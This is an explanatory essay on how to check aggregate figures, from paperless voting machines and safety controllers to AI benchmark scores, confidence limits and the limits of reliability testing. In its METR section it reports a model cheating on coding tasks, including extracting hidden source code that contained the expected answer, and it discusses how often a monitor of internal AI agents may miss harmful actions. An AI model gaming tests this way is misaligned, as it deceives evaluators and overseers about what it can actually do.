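# Checking AI systems that report only aggregate performance or safety figures

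## Why a reported total cannot show whether it is right

An aggregate figure is one number that summarises many cases, such as a candidate's vote total, the crash rate of a fleet of cars, or the percentage of exam questions that an AI model answered correctly. People rely on such figures because nobody has time to read every ballot or every answer. To check one, an outsider needs evidence about the cases behind it. Some systems, called summary-only systems here, report the figure but either keep no record of the cases or release none.

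A paperless touch-screen voting machine is the classic example of a system whose totals cannot be checked. The voter presses a name, and the machine writes an entry to its memory and prints totals when the polls close. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) points out that the voter cannot see the electronic entry, so nobody can check afterwards whether it matches what she pressed. If the loser demands a recount, officials can only read the same numbers from the same memory.

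The buyer of a safety controller, the small computer that shuts down a press or a boiler when a sensor signals danger, can face a similar problem. Suppose the maker quotes one dangerous failure per ten million hours of operation but does not disclose the hours, sites or failures used to calculate that rate. The buyer then cannot check whether it is right.

An AI developer may report that its new language model scored 80% on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. A program called a harness puts the questions to the model, collects the answers and marks them. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces a record of the test conditions, the content of each question, the model's response and its mark, but evaluators routinely discard this record once they have the score.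 Other researchers then have only averages to work with. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, fits a statistical model to average scores from many benchmarks because more detailed results aren't available for many of those benchmarks.

### Many sets of cases, one total

Suppose that a test has 50 questions and a model gets 40 right. The ten wrong answers can fall on any ten of the fifty questions, and the number of ways to choose ten from fifty is

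50! / (10! × 40!) = 10,272,278,170,

or about 10.3 billion. Every one of those patterns gives a score of 80%.

A score of 40 out of 50 is consistent with about 10.3 billion patterns of right and wrong answers, and a hospital pharmacist considering the model would care a great deal which one occurred. Suppose ten of the questions concern drug doses. The model gets all ten right in about 848 million of the patterns and at least five wrong in about 186 million. In exactly one pattern, it gets all ten wrong and everything else right. These counts are not probabilities. A model's mistakes may well cluster in the subjects where it is weak, which would make the bad patterns far more likely than their share of the total suggests. The pharmacist cannot tell from the score which pattern occurred.

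Rates lose information in the same way. If the controller failed three times in 30 million hours, the maker can truthfully quote one failure per ten million hours. But suppose all three failures happened during the 300,000 hours that the controllers spent below freezing. For a buyer with an unheated plant, the relevant rate is one failure per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the rate on the data sheet.

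In real test results, the total often stays nearly the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that the model Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of its 90 answers when the researchers changed the form of the request. Eight changes corrected an error and seven introduced one, so the number of correct answers rose by one. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that each of its four models answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the 433 questions correctly in one language but incorrectly in the other, while the totals for the two languages were almost the same. A person who writes in only one of the languages encounters only the errors made in that language.

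The largest collection of such cases concerns compressed models, which developers have shrunk to reduce the cost of running them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gathers published results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and its compressed version on a single task. In 145 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Across all 145, the median share of questions on which the versions differed was 7.2%. In the most extreme tie, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely on short tests, as Singh notes, so this case illustrates how changes can cancel out but should not be taken as typical.

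Cancellation can hide large changes on some of the questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of meaningless words in front of benchmark questions and asked each question many times with and without them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed by 0.0 percentage points. On the 10% of questions that the padding harmed most, its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points, after a correction for sampling noise. The newer GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an overall change of 0.3 points and a fall of 10.0 points on the worst 10%.

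AI models with nearly equal accuracy can distort a study's result in opposite directions, depending on where their errors fall. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug-safety study of 10,000 patient records in which an AI model reads the notes and marks who had a bad reaction. They set the drug's true effect on the odds of a reaction at 1.0, on the scale that the study's statistical model uses. One simulated AI model, with 93.6% accuracy, missed reactions mainly among patients who took the drug, and the study estimated the effect at 0.37. Another, with 93.8% accuracy, missed them mainly among patients who did not take it, and the estimate was 1.43. A third, with only 85% accuracy but random errors, gave 0.62, which is closer to the truth than either. Choosing the most accurate of the three would have made the drug look much more dangerous than it was.

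The totals in these examples were all true, but a false total looks the same. If the test harness marks five wrong answers as right, a model with 35 right answers out of 50 scores 40, the same as a correctly scored model with 40 right answers. A reader can reject an impossible total, such as 52 out of 50, and can be suspicious of a surprising one, but can't detect an error from the total alone if the total is plausible.

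### Software independence

Paperless voting machines lack a property that election researchers call software independence. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006), a discussion draft for the committee then writing US voting-machine guidelines, calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software, whether a programmer's slip or a deliberate alteration, "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". Here "undetected" means that nobody has noticed the fault, and "undetectable" means that no evidence exists from which anybody could notice the change or error. Rivest and Wack assume that voting software contains unnoticed faults, and they ask that any such fault leave evidence if it changes the result. That evidence has to lie outside the software, since Rivest considers the code itself too hard to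 examine to count as evidence.

"Outcome" also has a narrow meaning here. Appel and Stark (2020) define it as the winning candidates or positions, not the exact tally. A scanner that miscounts three ballots in a landslide makes an error but doesn't change the outcome.

Software independence has a strong and a weak form. Both let officials discover that an outcome is wrong, but only the strong form lets them correct it without holding the election again. A paper trail may support either form. If the law accepts the printed slips as official ballots, officials can count them and declare the right winner. If the slips serve only to reveal errors, voters have to vote again.

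Rivest tests whether a voting system is software-independent by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software. If the adversary could change who wins without fear of being found out, the system is software-dependent. Paperless machines are software-dependent because the adversary's program would write the only record of the votes. With hand-marked paper ballots and an optical scanner, the adversary could make the scanner print any total, but a hand count of the ballots would reveal the change.

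Rivest uses the adversary to stand for everything that programmers and testers fail to catch, even a pair of transposed characters. Asking a vendor the question therefore doesn't imply that anyone suspects it of dishonesty.

The thought experiment rests on a distinction between software that is correct and software that others can be assured is correct. Rivest grants that the code in a paperless machine "may well be correct", but argues that it is impossible in practice to convince oneself or anyone else that it is. Tests cover only some of what a complex program can do, and confirming that a machine runs the certified version does not rule out errors in that version. *Software Independence Revisited* (Rivest and Virza, 2016) observes that even with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, someone would still have to establish that the hardware is running that program and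 nothing that interferes with it.

People who trust nobody involved also need assurance that the total is right. A vendor's private confidence, even if well founded, doesn't give the losing side of an election that assurance. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* starts from the premise that someone with a stake in the result may distrust the voters, officials and equipment, and concludes that any observer should be able to verify the result from evidence.

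Rivest's answer is the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system." In a later talk to a hackers' convention, *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, Rivest (2025) allowed that a foreign country or even one of the candidates could supply the voting software, "As long as you audit!" That condition is essential because a system counts as software-independent if its records make an audit possible, even if nobody carries one out. Paper ballots that nobody examines provide no evidence about the result. Rivest and Virza endorse a formula from the election researchers Philip Stark and David Wagner, in which evidence equals auditability plus auditing.

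### What the mathematical version adds

Version 2.0 of the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which the Election Assistance Commission adopted in February 2021, includes the principle and extends it to hardware faults. The wording remained informal, however, and Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found gaps when they expressed it mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence*.

The definition of software independence holds the votes and everything else about the election fixed and lets the software vary over all possible replacements. It also fixes a list of lawful and practical audits, where an audit is any procedure that takes the evidence from a finished election and accepts or rejects the result. In one version of the definition, a system is software-independent if the list contains an audit that meets this condition for every possible replacement: either the announced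 result is one that the correct software could have produced, or the audit has some chance of rejecting it. Whether a system is software-independent therefore depends on which audits are on the list. A system that qualifies in one state may not qualify in another where the law forbids opening the ballot boxes.

Read literally, the 2006 definition also allows an audit that rejects every result, since that audit catches all the wrong ones. Jamroga and colleagues therefore require that an audit never reject a result that the correct software produced. A subtler problem is that the definition requires only "some chance" of catching a wrong result. They describe an election in which officials publish a scan of every ballot, and auditors add up the scans and then compare one randomly drawn paper ballot with its scan. If a cheating program has altered 2% of the scans, the auditors have only a 2%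 chance of catching it, but the system still meets the definition because the change is detectable in principle.

Their remedy is to attach numbers. Let ε be the largest chance that the audit rejects a right outcome, and δ the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one, both taken over everything the adversary might do. A full hand count of well-guarded ballots has ε = 0 and δ = 0. A risk-limiting audit, in which officials check a growing random sample of ballots until the chance of confirming a wrong winner is below a set limit, has ε = 0 and δ equal to that limit, say 0.05. Someone who ignores the evidence and rejects results by tossing a coin, biased or fair, gets ε + δ = 1. An audit is worth having only if

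ε + δ < 1.

### The thought experiment applied to an AI score

Rivest, Wack and Jamroga's group wrote about elections. Applying their test to AI evaluation goes beyond their papers and should be judged on its own merits.

If a developer publishes only a score and outsiders cannot test the model themselves, they could not tell if someone had secretly replaced the harness with a program that prints "80%" without ever running the model. The real harness and the fake one would give them identical evidence, so the evaluation is software-dependent in the same sense as the paperless voting machine.

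If the developer also publishes item-level results, meaning the model's answer and the mark for every question, the fake program must invent fifty answers, forty of them right. An outsider who marks the answers again will catch a harness that marked or added up wrongly, but not one that invented the answers, because the harness wrote the file she is marking. A paper-ballot election is better protected against this, since the voter marks or checks the ballot before the scanner reads it. However, anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun an AI evaluation as a check, which is hardly practical with an election. If the model is unreleased or the questions are secret, the outsider can't rerun the evaluation and must again take the developer's word.

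The test also requires deciding what counts as the "outcome" of an evaluation. If a model's reported score of 80.0% should have been 79.8%, the model still passed a threshold of 75%, but it did not beat a predecessor that scored 79.9%.

A score can be wrong or misleading even without an adversary. Singh rescored one model's output on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. The reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. This was a small exploratory check on one model and one task, but a reader of the score never sees the filter. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None came with item-level results for the tasks that supported the claim. Singh calls none of the claims false, and some are probably true, but as with Rivest's paperless machine, an outsider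 cannot confirm them from what the publishers released.

### Four kinds of check, and three tools

The least demanding request is for a breakdown, which reports the aggregate figure separately for parts of the data, such as precincts, operating temperatures or subjects. A breakdown by subject would have answered the pharmacist's question about doses, but it would not have exposed a fake harness, because a fake harness can print ten invented numbers as easily as one.

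A record is evidence of the individual cases, such as ballots, failure reports or files of questions with answers, kept so that others can work out the figure again. In a recount, someone works out the result again from the existing record without relying on the original software, so the recount is only as reliable as that record. In a re-run, someone repeats the test and produces a new record. This doesn't require the old record, but the result may differ even if the original was reported correctly, because many AI models do not give the same answer every time.

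Records are often too long to check in full, so auditors draw a random sample, in which every case has the same chance of inclusion and nobody can predict which cases will come up. Unpredictability matters as much as equal chances, because a record-keeper who knew the selection in advance could tidy up those cases and leave the rest. A moderate sample can be enough to detect errors. If 5% of the entries in a long record are wrong, a random sample of 60 entries has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of missing all the errors.

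A record can contain errors even if a sample of it contains none. The upper confidence limit is the highest error or failure rate that the data do not rule out at a stated level of confidence. For a sample of 60 entries with no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 4.9%. If the true error rate were 4.9%, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in twenty, and less often at any higher rate. A cautious reader therefore uses 4.9% rather than the observed rate of zero.

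The remaining tool, a hash, helps detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file by a public rule. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and with a good rule nobody can in practice construct a second file that has the same one. A developer who publishes the hash of a results file therefore cannot later hand over an edited version without being detected. Singh also used hashes to compare models, including a question only if the full text given to both models had the same hash. For some pairs on a public leaderboard, the two runs turned out to have no questions in common, which nobody could have known from the two scores. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but the contents may still have been false when someone wrote them.

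## Working out what the reported figure claims

An aggregate figure usually reaches the reader as a number and a few words, such as "80% on a benchmark" or "one failure per ten million hours". The words stand for a longer statement about which cases somebody counted, how, and under what conditions. Before asking for any record, the reader should write out that longer statement by answering six questions:

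1. What did the evaluators count, and what rule decided whether a case counted?
2. How many cases were there, and what is one case?
3. Under what conditions did they run the test or collect the data?
4. Which version of the system did they examine, and with which settings?
5. Who did the measuring, and what stake did they have in the result?
6. Which cases or results did they leave out?

If the publisher gives no answer, the reader writes "not stated" instead of guessing. Many missing answers will turn out not to matter, but a single one can change the reported figure severalfold.

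### An AI score: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, contains most of the information needed to explain the difference.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. The benchmark measures both whether a player finishes and how few actions the player needs, so Astra's score of 62.7% is not simply the share of games it won. The games came from a collection called Semi-Private. ARC Prize's post does not give the number of games in it, so the answer to the second question is "not stated" until the reader finds the number in the benchmark's own documentation.

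The conditions account for most of the gap. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

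ARC Prize also varied a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, since the 62.7% score used "max" effort and the 99.9% score used "high". Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 percentage points at "max" effort and 80.5 at "low". Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter. Each headline score is the best of the six in its column, which readers could not have known if ARC Prize had published only the best scores.

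ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter runs at "max". The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Those people would probably have needed more actions than the rest, so including them would have made the baseline easier to beat.

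Most of these details disappeared as the figure spread. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the score as 99.9% and did not name the harness in that paragraph. News outlets then compared 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored with the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. The comparison makes Astra's score nearly 13 times Sol's, but the ratio is about eight when both models use the Standard harness.

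Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol improved when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. Someone comparing models from different developers should use 62.7%, because every model is tested through the same interface. A customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's own features switched on may learn more from 99.9%. A full statement of the 62.7% figure would be: "GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3, as measured by ARC Prize with its Standard harness; this was its best score across six effort settings."

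### When the scoring rule is open to dispute

Evaluators can get very different figures from the same runs, depending on what they count as a success. This happened in June 2026 when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a person would need, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model can run for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

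METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which puts Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours.

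A small invented example shows how the rule does this. Suppose that a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 12 hours. It solves six honestly, cheats on six and fails the other eight. Its success rate is

- 6/20 = 30% if cheating counts as failure,
- 12/20 = 60% if cheating counts as success,
- 6/14 = 43% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts.

The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Twelve-hour tasks are therefore within the model's horizon under the second rule and beyond it under the other two. The effect was much larger for Sol, probably because the suite has few tasks long enough to measure a horizon of several days precisely, so reclassifying a handful of attempts can change the estimate substantially.

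METR attached a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, to two of the estimates. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 71-hour estimate can lie well outside the first interval because each interval allows for chance under one scoring rule but not for the choice between rules. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

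No rule for scoring cheating is neutral. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and says the wording of the prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

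The fifth question also needs a careful answer here, because METR is independent of OpenAI but worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's staff to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

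### A safety figure: one blocked decision in 47,000

Safety figures often count a stand-in for harm, because harm is hard to count. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on the AI agents that work inside the company. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A program called an online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked 0.002% of them, or about one in 47,000.

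The figure counts blocks, which can differ from the number of dangerous decisions because a monitor can stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones. At one block per 47,000 actions, the month's billion actions produced about 21,000 blocks. Suppose that every block was justified. Then about 2,300 harmful actions got through if the monitor catches 90% of them, or about 189,000 if it catches 10%. The published rate is the same in both cases, and a monitor that missed more of the same harmful actions would make it lower.

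The choice of unit also has a large effect on how people read a figure. Suppose the monitor blocked one decision in 47,000. If a typical task took 1,000 decisions and no task had more than one block, the monitor would have intervened in about one task in 47. Both figures would describe the same events, but most people would find the per-task figure more worrying.

Anthropic used its own monitor to measure the rate among its own agents. The agents were doing Anthropic's research and engineering, so the rate may not carry over to customers who use Claude for other work. Neither Raj nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* names the versions of Claude involved or describes how suspicious an action must look before the monitor blocks it. A stricter threshold would raise the rate even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

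The rate also leaves out whatever Anthropic discovered later. A second system examines the agents' activity afterward and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, each a log of one agent's work. According to Mint, these go to further automated review, and a person sees about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. An estimate of how many harmful actions the online monitor missed would have to use evidence of this kind.

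The full claim is that in August 2026 Anthropic's own monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that Anthropic analysed from its internal agents. Anthropic does not state how many harmful actions the monitor missed or how many harmless ones it blocked. The claim is much weaker than a claim that the agents are safe, but it is still useful, especially if Anthropic publishes the figure every month and keeps the monitor the same.

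Another figure from the same release changed meaning within a day as it was reported. Raj and Mint both report that, in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the power used for the AI-driven part of that research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". This wording widens the denominator from research computing to all computing and narrows the numerator from safety work to monitoring. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, 6% of research computing would be 3% of the total. The reader should therefore answer the six questions from the publisher's own text wherever possible.

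### Who did the measuring

The most widely reported figure in Anthropic's release was 26%, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", up from less than 1% in February. It comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

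The share of the work that AI does depends on which level one counts from. It is zero at AL5, 26% at AL4, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. The last figure includes the 26%, so the share at AL3 ("collaborates") alone is at least 64%. Ghaffary's article gives about 90% for collaboration, as if that figure excluded the 26%.

Distinguishing "close direction" from "supervision" takes judgement, so it matters who assigns the ratings. Neither Mint nor Raj reports who or what did so, but Anthropic was measuring its own work, and its investors and critics both care about the result. According to Mint, Anthropic built the measurement from internal records, including Slack messages. A rater that slightly favoured "leads" in borderline cases could move several points from one level to the other, and an outsider without those messages could not detect it. A constant bias would distort the rise since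 February much less than the figure for either month, provided Anthropic used the same rater and the same kinds of record for both.

The figure also depends on how the index weights tasks. If Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each and people lead 74 that take four hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. Neither Raj nor Mint describes the weighting.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes an outside measurement of a related quantity. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure measures speed, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had redacted much of the report and that the redactions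 make METR's work harder for others to check.

### How often the answers are missing

ARC Prize and METR published far more about their figures than most evaluators do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, measured how much information is usually missing. They reviewed 52 papers that recommend how to evaluate AI systems or report the results, and used them to list what a report should contain. They then built a tool that collects published results from existing databases and leaderboards and marks missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results contributed by 30 organisations.

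Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For most tests they checked only for the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. The length limit was missing in 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature in 93.9%. For tests of agents they also checked for a plan and a set of limits for the run, and no result included either. Both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers 0.0%.

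A missing setting in this collection means the source the tool read did not contain it. A developer may have published the temperature in an appendix that the tool never saw. Even the 3.5% of results with nothing missing may be hard to repeat, because the list of settings leaves out the hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

The benchmarks themselves appear to be even less completely documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information, or three of 28 fields. But the tool takes much of this information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The low median probably reflects gaps in that collection as well as in what benchmark designers publish.

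Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were most often the only source for tests of agents, but even there their share was 15.1%. For safety benchmarks it was 0.8%. The main concern is the lack of a second result to compare with the first.

When several organisations reported results, they often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The paper also reports that only 7.2% of all the pairs reported by more than one party showed such a difference. This figure is much lower, probably because many of those pairs have no measure in common, so no difference could appear. Anyone who quotes either percentage should say what it is a percentage of.

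Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling noise. If two organisations each test the same model on 200 questions, drawn separately from a large pool of which the model can answer 80%, their scores will differ by more than five points about one time in five by chance. With 10,000 questions each, this would almost never happen. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, though this is less likely where both organisations used the same questions. The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and the 181 groups include only those that more than one organisation chose to test. The study gives good reason to expect evaluators to disagree, but 51.9% is not an estimate of how often published scores in general are wrong.

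Reporting standards are meant to get publishers to answer such questions in advance. Under most of them, the evaluator fills in a form or checklist. Reuel and colleagues observe that this takes a lot of work and that few developers do it. They compare their tool with 15 earlier efforts, including a standard called STREAM. They classify STREAM as covering part of what a report should contain, but not logs of the test runs or descriptions of the benchmarks. Evaluation Cards combine all three, and the tool fills in the fields automatically.

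The tool also replaces a benchmark's name with a full path. For instance, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a statement about accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, a version of that mathematics test, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. This answers much of the first question on the checklist.

Automatic collection can find only what somebody has already published. Trial runs and changes made halfway through a test usually go unpublished, although they bear directly on what the evaluators left out. A form can at least include questions about them. Even a complete card doesn't show that the result is right, because a fake harness could supply the settings too.

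## How much testing and past performance can prove

Once a reader has written out what a figure claims, the next step is to check whether the publisher did enough testing to support it. This often requires only the number of trials or hours and a line of arithmetic. The check matters most when the publisher reports no failures, because readers can easily mistake "no failures in testing" for "failures are too rare to matter".

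### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and that the result of one use has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% upper confidence limit, a clean run of n trials has a one-in-twenty chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

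n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a random sample of n entries contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 entries it gives 3/60, or 5%, close to the exact limit of 4.9%.

For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. Failures also raise it. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The maker of the safety controller in the first section saw three failures in 30 million hours and quoted a rate of one per 10 million hours. The 95% upper limit from the same data is about one per 3.9 million hours.

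Suppose an AI developer gives a chatbot 1,000 prompts and finds no harmful answers. The limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the chatbot receives ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test does not rule out 30,000. To bring the limit down to one harmful answer a day, the developer would need to test 30 million prompts without a failure.

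Even the 0.3% assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users send and that each is a separate trial. Test writers often make many prompts from one template by changing names or details. If the 1,000 prompts came from 50 templates, and the versions of each template always succeeded or failed together, the developer would have run only 50 separate trials. The limit would then be about 6%.

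Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

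A fleet has to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing this test. At the human rate, there would be three deaths on average in 275 million miles, so a fleet as safe as people would finish without a death only 5% of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would fail about 78% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the cars are worse than people. After a failure, the evaluators need data from more miles, and they should count the deaths rather than require that there be none.

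### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation's best-known safety target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine, to support a claim that a system meets this target. The target is less strict than it sounds. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, it still leaves about a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

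In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average. One machine would take about 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 machines running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

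Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem with reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment. After six bugs had been removed, the test program still failed on about 8 inputs in 10,000. To meet the target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years. As a program improves, its remaining bugs cause failures less often, so they take longer to find.

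Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when two or more are wrong at once. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Ordinary testing could establish the first rate, and the second could be calculated from it.

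The argument then depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even teams that never meet can produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are hard to handle. An input that causes one version to fail is therefore more likely than average to cause another to fail.

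Testing also cannot confirm that the versions in a very reliable system fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence would imply a system failure rate of about 3 in ten billion hours. If shared faults actually caused a failure every ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no shared failure. Someone who took that result as proof of independence would publish a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

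Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing drop to about 16 months. They set this case aside because a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs every second. But an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, is closer to the exception.

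### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a rational person should believe after watching a system run without failure. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with some degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with no opinion at all about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

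t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer starts with no strong belief about a system's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer needs to have seen a billion already. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. In one example, someone who can test for 1,000 hours but wants to believe in a median of a million hours before failure has to believe in roughly that median before the test begins.

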